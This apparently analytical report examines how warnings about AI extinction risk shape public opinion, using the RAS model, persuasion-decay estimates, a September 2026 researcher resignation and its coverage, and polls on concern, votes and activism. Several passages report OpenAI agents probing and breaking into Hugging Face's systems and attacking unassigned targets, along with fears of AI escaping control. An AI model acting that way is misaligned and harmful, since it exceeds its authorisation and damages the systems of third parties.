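The political scientist John Zaller set out an influential theory of these changes in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A person must first receive a message, by coming across it and understanding it, and then accept it. When a pollster asks a question, the person answers from whichever considerations come to mind. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a Masaryk University course handout, includes the rule that recent considerations come to mind more easily. A message's effect can therefore fade as newer considerations crowd out older ones, even if nobody has argued against the message.

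The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. People who pay more attention to politics receive more messages, but they also reject more of them because they know more about which ones conflict with their values. The next table uses invented figures to show this for a message that runs against people's existing leanings.

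| Attention to politics | Accept it once received | Receive a quiet message | Change their view | Receive a loud message | Change their view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 80% | 10% | 8% | 70% | 56% |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 25% | 90% | 45% |
| High | 10% | 90% | 9% | 100% | 10% |

When a message gets little publicity, people who pay moderate attention to politics change their opinions most, because they follow it enough to hear the message but know too little to reject it. A heavily publicized message reaches even people who ignore politics, and their opinions change most. Adambrown.info's study notes on the book give contested House elections as an example of the first pattern and presidential elections as an example of the second. According to the notes, the most attentive people change most when they have little partisan reason to resist the message.

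AI risk may still be in that last position, since the parties have not fully taken sides. If highly attentive people accepted half of the warnings they received, even a quiet warning would change the views of 45% of them, more than in either of the other groups. The survey at the Harvard talk could test only whether people accepted the warning, because everyone in the hall received it. Its finding that newcomers to the subject changed their views most therefore does not necessarily contradict this estimate.

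Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing messages. Suppose a quiet warning about AI makes 25% of people with moderate attention more worried. An equally quiet reassurance reaches 50% of them and makes a different 25% less worried by the same amount, so the average doesn't move. If the reassurance reaches only 20%, it makes 10% less worried, leaving a net 15% more worried. A poll can't distinguish cancelling from forgetting, because an early rise in worry disappears in both cases.

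The evidence for the model is mixed. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it on Canada's 1988 election, which parties fought mainly over free trade with the United States. As the model predicts, 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who knew, the most aware were no more likely than others to hold an opinion that matched their general leanings. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, defends the core of the model but concedes that his book understated how many opinions leaders can't easily shape.

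### Delayed effects in studies of AI risk

Searches found no study of AI risk that questioned people again after a delay or varied how many times they saw a message. Kestin and Soares measured opinion within one session, as did the experiments with articles, headlines and clips. The usual effect on answers about extinction is 1% to 7% of the scale. If it fades as the effects of the opinion articles did, 0.5% to 3.5% of the scale would remain after a month. If it has a half-life of four days, less than a tenth of it would remain after two weeks.

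The growth in public awareness of extinction risk since late 2022 doesn't show that effects last, because a steady supply of new stories and videos could produce it even if people soon forgot each one.

To test these effects directly, researchers could randomly assign people to read no articles about AI risk, one article, or one a week for four weeks, then survey everyone a week and a month after the last article. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI headlines suggest that researchers could recruit a large enough sample.

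### One large effect or many small ones

Suppose that one striking appeal raises concern about AI by 6 points among the people it reaches, and that the effect halves every week. Another group sees a weaker item every week, which raises concern by 1 point and fades at the same rate. The total effect on the second group depends on the dose-response curve. If repetition only refreshes people's memory, each item restores the effect to 1 point. If the effects add up, each item adds a full point to whatever remains.

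| Week | One 6-point appeal | Weekly item, topping up | Weekly item, adding up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average over all ten weeks | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

The weekly item overtakes the single appeal in week three if its effects add up, and in week four if they don't. Its effect never exceeds 2 points, because at that level the group loses a point each week and gains one back. The single appeal works better for a vote in the second week but has almost no effect on one in the tenth.

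The advantage of repetition shrinks if part of an effect is permanent. If the appeal's effect halves once and then stays, as the opinion articles' effects did, it is still 3 points in week ten, more than either weekly column. If the effects of weekly items lasted in the same way, each item would add a lasting half point, and their combined effect would overtake the appeal's in week six and reach 5.5 points by week ten.

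Hill and colleagues found something similar in real campaigns. They estimate that if people see a presidential candidate's advertisements twice a day for six weeks and the opponent's once a day, the candidate gains 2.9 points by election day. About half of that gain comes from the last week's advertisements, and the rest comes from the remaining effect of the previous five weeks. In races for lower offices, almost all of the gain comes from the last week.

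A podcast host and a newspaper can both return to AI every week, but the host is more likely to reach the same people each time. Suppose ten weekly news items instead reach ten different groups of equal size. In week ten, the latest group is 1 point more concerned, the one before it half a point, and so on. Added across the groups, these increases total about 2 points. A host who reaches one group of that size every week produces the same total if repeated effects add up, but half as much if each episode only restores the effect to 1 point.

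## When a direct statement becomes news: September 2026 and the polls

Journalists report what individuals post, the individuals give interviews about it, and other people respond to all of this. As a result, someone can hear a researcher's warning about AI three times in a day without seeing the original post. The earlier comparison between a podcast host and a newspaper left out this overlap, because it treated them as separate sources, each with its own message.

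### The two-step flow

The best-known account of how messages spread this way is *Personal Influence*, a 1955 book by the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld. Lazarsfeld had earlier studied how people in an Ohio county chose a candidate in 1940, and found that they mentioned conversations about the campaign more often than radio or print. He and his colleagues proposed a "two-step flow", in which ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", ordinary people with a strong interest in a subject, and then to friends and relatives who follow it less closely. Katz and Lazarsfeld investigated this by asking roughly 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, who influenced them on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs.

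*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) gives a recent example. After Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, a friend of Forlini's who covers arts and culture asked her in a group chat what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse". The friend had heard the warning and turned to Forlini, who reports on AI for Fortune, as the person she knew who was most likely to understand it. Forlini's answer may have influenced the friend more than Coxon's posts did, but view counts would not measure that influence.

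On social media, a message can go through more steps, and the press may cover it later. The investor Bill Ackman quoted Coxon's post and called it worrying, and the politician Andrew Yang and the commentator Krystal Ball also responded, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026). The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Many of these people's followers had probably never heard of Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, and may have trusted the person who passed on his warning more than they trusted him.

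### Direct and indirect effects

When a speech leads to news stories, its effect on opinion has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (extra stories × effect of each story)

In a hypothetical example, a speech raises national concern about AI by 0.2 percentage points through the people who watch it. It also leads to 40 news stories, each of which raises concern by 0.02 points, for a total of 0.8 points. One researcher might conclude that the press mattered four times as much as the speech. Another might credit the speech with the full 1-point increase, because none of the stories would have existed without it. Both researchers use the same numbers, so a comparison of the two channels has to state which one gets credit for coverage of a direct statement.

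Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle used this kind of reasoning, called path analysis, in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, a 2017 study of American opinion on climate change from 2001 to 2013. They estimated the effects of elite cues and media coverage together, so that a politician's signal could affect concern both directly and through the news. In an earlier study with Craig Jenkins, which combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern, elite cues and the state of the economy had the largest effects. News coverage also mattered, but it depended largely on those two factors.

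If public opinion on AI works the same way, much of the effect of press coverage starts with someone's decision to speak. But neither study was an experiment, and politicians may talk about climate change more when they see that voters already care. The cues also came mostly from politicians, whom reporters cover routinely, while Coxon was almost unknown. Quarterly data would not help with September 2026, because his posts, the coverage and the replies all came within five days.

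### From the first post to the first reports

AI risk was in the news before Coxon resigned. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology companies signed an open letter calling for collective action to prepare for superintelligence, according to TheWrap (2026).

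The web address of a post on X includes a number that encodes when it was posted. Based on the addresses Forlini links to, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, also agreed publicly that day.

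| California time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 September, 5.04 pm | Coxon publishes the first of seven posts |
| 8 September, 6.27 pm | Hubinger agrees with him |
| 9 September, 12.33 am | The technology site TNW reports both |
| 10 September, 1.24 pm | Fortune reports over 150 million views |
| 11 September | Joe Benton, another former Anthropic researcher, explains why he left |
| 12 September, by 7.40 am | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown |
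| 13 September | The first of the polls begins |

The TNW article *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) appeared seven and a half hours after Coxon's first post. Its readers learned about the resignation and Hubinger's agreement at the same time, so they received a stronger warning than people who had seen only the first post, because a senior employee still at the company had backed it.

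Forlini's figure of over 150 million views is the best documented, because it comes from a named reporter at a known time. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), gives 169 million by 13 September. If both figures are right, nearly nine-tenths of those views came in the first two days, and the average rate then fell from about 3.4 million an hour to less than 0.3 million. The extra Twitter discussion that King and colleagues measured after news articles was similarly brief.

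paddo also calculates that Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's posts about leaving OpenAI in 2024, which implies about 6 million for Leike. Leike had helped lead a safety team and was much better known among AI researchers, so the speaker's prominence doesn't explain the difference. Forlini suggests that the Hugging Face breach had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong, that they were already worried about jobs and data centres, and that Hubinger's quick agreement made the warning seem more serious. All of these are plausible, but two resignations are too few to test them.

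### How the message changed

Coxon began giving interviews the same day, according to Forlini. He had written in a post that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On CNN he added a qualification missing from that post, telling Anderson Cooper that there was no risk of extinction "right now" because current models weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. But he gave the Wall Street Journal an earlier date, saying that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

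Interviews also brought out some facts that made Coxon more convincing and some that made him less so. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, which summarises his interview with Axios, reports that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested. He also said he hadn't personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals.

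Some details changed by accident as people retold the story. TRT Haber turned Coxon's "by the end of the decade" into "within 10 years", which more than doubled the time left. paddo made the opposite mistake, changing "within the next decade" in Hubinger's estimate to "this decade". An experiment that compared the original posts with real news reports would therefore compare slightly different claims as well as different channels.

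Press coverage also brought criticism. In her commentary, Forlini complained that Coxon gave no proof, specific examples or proposals for new laws. The journalist Taylor Lorenz had made a similar complaint on X within five hours of Coxon's first post. If replies weaken warnings, as AI Impacts' small study suggested, some readers of the coverage may have been less persuaded than people who saw only the posts.

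### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay on his own website. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could outpace people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

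Amodei proposed that outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments seek a wider international agreement. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. Amodei didn't ask companies to stop training models. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), an Associated Press report.

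*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), a French version presented as the full text, has an estimated reading time of 31 minutes. Most people will have encountered only a sentence or two of it. The summary above the Axios report, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), mentions a takeover of the internet "as soon as six months from now" but omits the later end of Amodei's range, while the Associated Press included both ends. Amodei also made his case in a television interview for CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

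Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed that companies should slow down, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". In four days, the story had changed from one employee accusing AI companies to the heads of those companies asking for a slowdown. Coxon's posts may have prompted Amodei to publish when he did, but he could also have been preparing the 31-minute essay for weeks. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the same question for some time.

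### What the polls asked

In Public First's poll for Politico, 17% of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov polled 2,051 adults for CBS from 16 to 18 September, and Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 in the four days to 20 September. All three polls have margins of error between 2 and 3 points.

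| Poll | Date in 2026 | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | Whether AI will act on its own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | Whether slowing AI development would be good | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
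| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

The headline results on survival and extinction range from 33% to 73%, mainly because some include milder answers. The share of Americans who gave a strong answer varies much less, from 33% to 38%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were "very concerned" and another 35% "somewhat concerned", for a total of 73%. In Politico's poll, 37% chose one of the two strongest answers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the ABC poll's figure of 33% for a "high risk".

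The same applies to policy. When Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. AP-NORC asked about the speed of development and government priorities. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

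In The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That would be about 186 million adults. People often overstate how closely they follow the news, but X alone could not account for a figure this large. Even if a quarter of American adults used X and all of them saw the news there, at least 44 of the 69 percentage points would be people who heard some other way, most of them probably from the press or other people. The question was about companies, though, so it measures the reach of Amodei's and Altman's appeals better than the reach of Coxon's posts.

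### Distrusted leaders and believable warnings

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had "not so much", and 3% trusted them a lot. Trust in businesses generally is also low. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Bentley University and Gallup survey from before September in which 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

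A person can distrust Amodei to run a safe company and still believe him when he describes the danger. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity really believed it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Distrust could even make the warning more frightening, because people would be relying on leaders they distrust to control the danger. Neither poll asked about researchers such as Coxon, who had left his company and had less to gain from making its products sound powerful.

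### Before and after

These polls can't show on their own whether opinion moved in September. That requires the same question before and after 8 September. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was also about 1,277 people, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) = 0.019

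or 1.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 3.8 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. With no real change, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would still appear about 12% of the time. Weighting the answers to match the population makes the uncertainty slightly larger. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise of 3 points, each poll would need about 4,100 people.

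If the rise was real and news of the slowdown calls caused all of it, the persuasion rate was 0.03/(0.69 × 0.64), or about 7% of the people who followed the news and didn't already think AI was having a negative impact. That is believable and matches the 7% from Roniger's fearful article, but the poll is also consistent with a rate of zero.

Quinnipiac's question about daily life shows no rise in concern. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The March figure was 11% higher than in April 2025, probably meaning 11 percentage points, so the increase came before anyone had heard of Coxon. But neither Quinnipiac's question nor the Reuters/Ipsos one asked about extinction, and people can become more afraid of extinction without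 expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

Opinion may have shifted more on a question closer to AI risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The title suggests a clearer change than Reuters/Ipsos found, but the party figures alone don't show when it happened.

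YouGov has the most relevant long series of polls. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults it surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). YouGov found 43% in November, and the figure was 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. The April poll came days after Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time article and an open letter calling for a six-month pause, so concern may have fallen as their effect wore off. But over much of the same period, more people in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction, which may mean that people remembered the idea but worried about it less.

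Concern then started to rise again after March 2025 (YouGov, 2025). Later, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. The 27-point difference between YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 doesn't measure how much concern rose, because the questions differed. YouGov asked whether AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems *could potentially* threaten it, which is easier to be concerned about.

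The growing gap between liberals and conservatives is consistent with elite cues, since Sanders proposed a ban and Trump opposed it, but it may have started earlier. In a poll of 1,004 voters that ended on 2 March 2026, 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters (Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*). In October's ABC poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. The parties may have changed places between the two polls, or, since the questions were different, Republicans may worry more than Democrats about losing control to AI but less about extinction.

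The latest surveys in other long-running series came too early to measure any change in September. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in the last survey, in June 2026. ChatGPT's spread, the first big wave of news about it and the best-known open letters on AI risk all came during that rise, so their effects are hard to separate, as are those of the events of September 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI became less favorable that year after two years of improvement. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, also before Coxon resigned.

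### Why the month can't separate the channels

Nobody polled the country between Coxon's posts on 8 September and Amodei's essay on 12 September. The earliest of these polls began on 13 September, after the posts, the replies, the interviews, the essay and several days of coverage. Comparing August with late September would therefore measure the combined effect of all of these, however large the sample.

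The July breach makes the problem worse because it was also a cause of the direct statements. Coxon called incidents like it "warning shots", and Amodei gave it as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. The breach also had its own effect on anyone who read about it, and it stayed in the news. On 16 September, while pollsters were in the field, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the attack.

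Even perfect measurements might not show how much each cause contributed. Suppose that the breach alone would have raised concern by 1 point and the posts alone by half a point, but that together they raised it by 3 points because each made the other more believable. The extra 1.5 points come from the combination and can't be credited to either cause alone. Leike's much smaller audience in 2024 is consistent with this possibility, since he had no recent breach to point to when he resigned.

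### Evidence that could separate them

Hourly search data would help separate the effect of the posts from that of press coverage on the first night. If searches for AI and extinction rose between Coxon's first post at 5.04 pm and the first news reports, the posts and the people who shared them must have caused most of that rise. Researchers could also look for further jumps after the TNW report, the CNN interview and Amodei's essay. They would need the publication time of every early report, since one that appeared at 7 pm would leave only about two hours before press coverage began. A rise in searches would show that people were curious, but not whether they had been persuaded.

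To measure a change in opinion, researchers need people whose views they already know. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. A third round in the autumn would have allowed a comparison of opinion before and after the posts. It would be even more useful to question the same people each time and to ask them within days of a big story where they first heard it, before they forget.

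Such a panel would have to be large. Suppose 2,000 people take part, of whom 200 first heard about the resignation from the posts and 1,000 from the press. If changes in people's estimates of extinction risk have a standard deviation of 20 points, the study would usually detect a difference between the two groups only if it was more than about 4 points. Most single messages about AI move such estimates by 1 to 7 points in total. People who follow AI researchers on X also differ from people who watch the evening news, so the channel might not be the cause of any difference between the groups.

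Comparing countries avoids some of these difficulties. Public First asked its questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain on the same days as in the United States. In each of the six countries, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The American result of 63% is near the top of that range, but it may have been there in August too. Without an earlier round of the same poll, researchers can't check whether concern rose more where the resignation got more coverage.

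Random assignment would give the clearest answer. On the day of the next prominent resignation, researchers could send some panel members the original posts, others a news report about the posts, and the rest nothing, then survey everyone that evening. They would have to prepare the questionnaire in advance, because most of the group that received nothing would probably have heard the news by the following day.

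## Whether changed views lead to priorities, votes and action

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A month later, fewer than one voter in 200 named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. Both results can be accurate, because people can sincerely worry about a danger and still give their votes, time and money to other things.

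### From worry to action

Most voters oppose superintelligence when pollsters ask about it directly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

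Voters give AI far less priority when they weigh it against other issues. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue. Under 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important in deciding their vote, placing the subject joint 19th, while the economy came first with 22%. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% of voters picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

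Even fewer people take action. ControlAI, the nonprofit that sponsored a SciShow episode on AI risk, says it has helped Americans send over 195,000 messages urging elected officials to ban the development of superintelligence. That is about 7 messages for every 10,000 adults.

| Response | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% |
| Oppose companies building superintelligent AI (Bryson Gillette) | 58% |
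| Call AI the country's most important problem (Reuters/Ipsos) | 3% |
| Call AI or data centres the most important issue for their vote (New York Times/Siena) | Under 0.5% |
| Have sent a message to an official through ControlAI | Under 0.1% |

Different people answered each question, so the table doesn't follow one group from worry to action. But the fall from 58% to 3% is too big for differences between the samples to explain. The Reuters/Ipsos and New York Times/Siena polls counted only each person's top issue, which lowers the figures for AI and hides many changes in priorities. If someone used to rank AI 15th among the country's problems and now ranks it second, neither poll would show the change.

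A vote is an even less precise way to express a view on AI, because each candidate also has positions on other issues. AI can affect the choice only if the candidates disagree about it and the voter knows they do. People can write to an official about AI alone, but they may doubt that one letter will change anything.

### Jobs, children and extinction

AI may rank low because campaigners talk about the wrong danger, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues. Two of its four authors, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI risk. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They write as campaigners for stronger regulation, including protection against extinction, so they had no obvious reason to hope that warnings about extinction would work poorly.

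In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about human relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues treat jobs and relationships as the subjects most likely to mobilise people. But they also report that about 60% of people in various polls worry about losing control of AI, so the level of concern is no reason to expect either subject to mobilise more people than loss of control would.

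Trippenbach and colleagues also sorted the survey's respondents into 20 groups to find those most concerned about AI and most willing to act. One promising group, which they call World Guardians, includes about 31 million people across the five countries. They are older and better off than average, often sign petitions, and prefer traditional television news. Press coverage may therefore reach them more easily than a YouTube channel would.

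The stronger evidence about themes comes from a test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

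Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about existential risk had the lowest. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18), so chance is unlikely to explain large differences between them.

These scores are relative, however. People had to pick a best and a worst message in every question, even if all four messages would prompt them to act or none would. Extinction could come last if 30% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 28% after reading about extinction, and it could also come last if those figures were 2% and 0.1%. Nobody in the test signed anything, and there was no group that saw no message.

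People are also poor judges of what changes their minds. AI Impacts' participants found the irrelevant argument about music compelling, although it did little to raise their estimates. Similarly, jobs were Trippenbach and colleagues' most successful theme, and people in their focus groups cared deeply about them, but they rarely saw the threat to jobs as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

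Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, pulled down the average for mental health. People chose the other mental health messages as best about as often as worst. One or two badly worded messages could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

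The test compared themes, not channels, so it can't show whether a podcast host or a newspaper would get more people to act with the same message. It does suggest that comparing the two could mislead, because journalists cover AI's effects on jobs, schools and electricity bills, while many individuals who warn the public directly about AI talk about extinction. If news coverage mobilised more people, the reason could be the subjects it covers rather than the channel.

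### Had three years of warnings failed?

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that extinction warnings have already been tried. Well-known scientists and executives issued them repeatedly from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 to the autumn of 2025, and no mass movement followed. Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives.

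They acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects. Roniger's experiment gives some reason to doubt the first, because her fearful article left readers slightly more willing to read or talk about AI risk, not less.

Their main evidence on the public's response is Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, and barely rose that November in response to an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Those searches then rose, and searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply.

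This is suggestive, but Google's figures show relative popularity, not the number of searches, so a small topic looks flat beside a very large one. When "AI extinction" is charted alone, interest grows from a low base. Someone alarmed by Yudkowsky's article might also have searched for his name or gone straight to YouTube. Looking up a news story about a death doesn't mean someone has joined a movement, either. The rise in searches for "AI regulation" is better evidence for the argument, because it shows that some people went on from the story to look up what governments could do. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative and say that donation or membership figures would be better.

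The events of autumn 2026 weaken part of their argument. They had found no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing. Since then, most Americans have followed the calls for a slowdown, and warnings about extinction have appeared in election campaigns. Hashim and colleagues report that one campaign advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns seldom pay to broadcast messages they think voters will dismiss, although Hewitt and colleagues' work on advertising suggests that campaigns often can't tell which messages persuade.

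The argument that everyday harms mobilise people more than distant ones has held up better. AI was still near the bottom of voters' priorities in October, and when large numbers of people did vote on something connected with AI, it was the building of data centres near their homes. But Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended jobs and children as themes, and data centres were not among the six they tested. Opposition to data centres may have spread because each has a specific site and a planning meeting where neighbours can try to block it.

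### Letters, members and donations

An action rate is the number of people who act divided by the number reached. Neither number is available for ControlAI's 195,000 messages. ControlAI counted messages rather than people, and each American in a state has one representative and two senators, so 65,000 people who wrote to all three would produce the total. The count is ControlAI's own, and the group has an interest in showing supporters and funders a large number. It doesn't say how many people saw its appeals, or how many messages came from videos, emails or news stories.

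Video view counts allow a rough check. The Philadelphia Inquirer gave counts for two of ControlAI's paid video collaborations, which total 3.4 million. If 65,000 people had written to officials and all of them had come from those two videos, the rate would be about 1.9 per 100 views. That is almost the rate at which viewers of 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027* video subscribed to its channel. Subscribing takes one click, and writing to Congress takes more effort even with a form that fills in most of the letter, so the true rate for the videos is probably far lower.

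No AI-risk campaign appears to publish how many people joined or donated after a particular podcast or news story. The numbers would probably be small. In Chmel and colleagues' experiment, even following creators for five months didn't increase voting or protest, and the news articles in King and colleagues' study prompted only a tiny share of adults to post on social media.

Even a complete count of the people who acted after seeing a message would include some who would have acted anyway. Suppose a million people see a video and 2,000 of them write to an official. If 1,500 of those were existing supporters who would have written that month without it, the video prompted 500 letters, a rate of 0.05% rather than 0.2%. A campaign could estimate this effect by showing the video first in some randomly chosen districts and comparing how many people write from those districts and from the rest.

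The campaign could also compare channels by giving each video, podcast and newsletter its own link to the letter form. This would favour direct channels, because a creator can end a video by asking viewers to click a link, while a news report usually doesn't ask its readers to do anything. If someone reads about AI in a newspaper on Monday and clicks a creator's link on Friday, the campaign would credit only the creator.

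### What drove votes in November 2026

Polls taken around the midterm elections seem to contradict each other. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But over half of voters in exit polls called AI data centres a major factor (CBS News, 2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

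In one question, voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and roughly nine in ten did so for government corruption and for the cost of living, according to CBS News's overview of exit polls (2026). In the other, they had to pick a single issue from a list, and the economy came first and the state of democracy second. So data centres mattered to many voters, but AI probably decided very few votes.

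A few votes can matter in a close race. Hashim and colleagues quote Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of political groups (separate from the polling firm of the same name) that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. He argues that politicians win by combining small groups of voters who care intensely about one issue. Suppose 1% of voters choose a candidate because of AI, and half of them would otherwise have backed the other candidate. Then 0.5% of voters switch sides, which changes the winning margin by 1 percentage point. That could change the result in a handful of seats, provided that the switchers live where the race is close and don't cancel each other out.

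### Forty of 41 ballot measures

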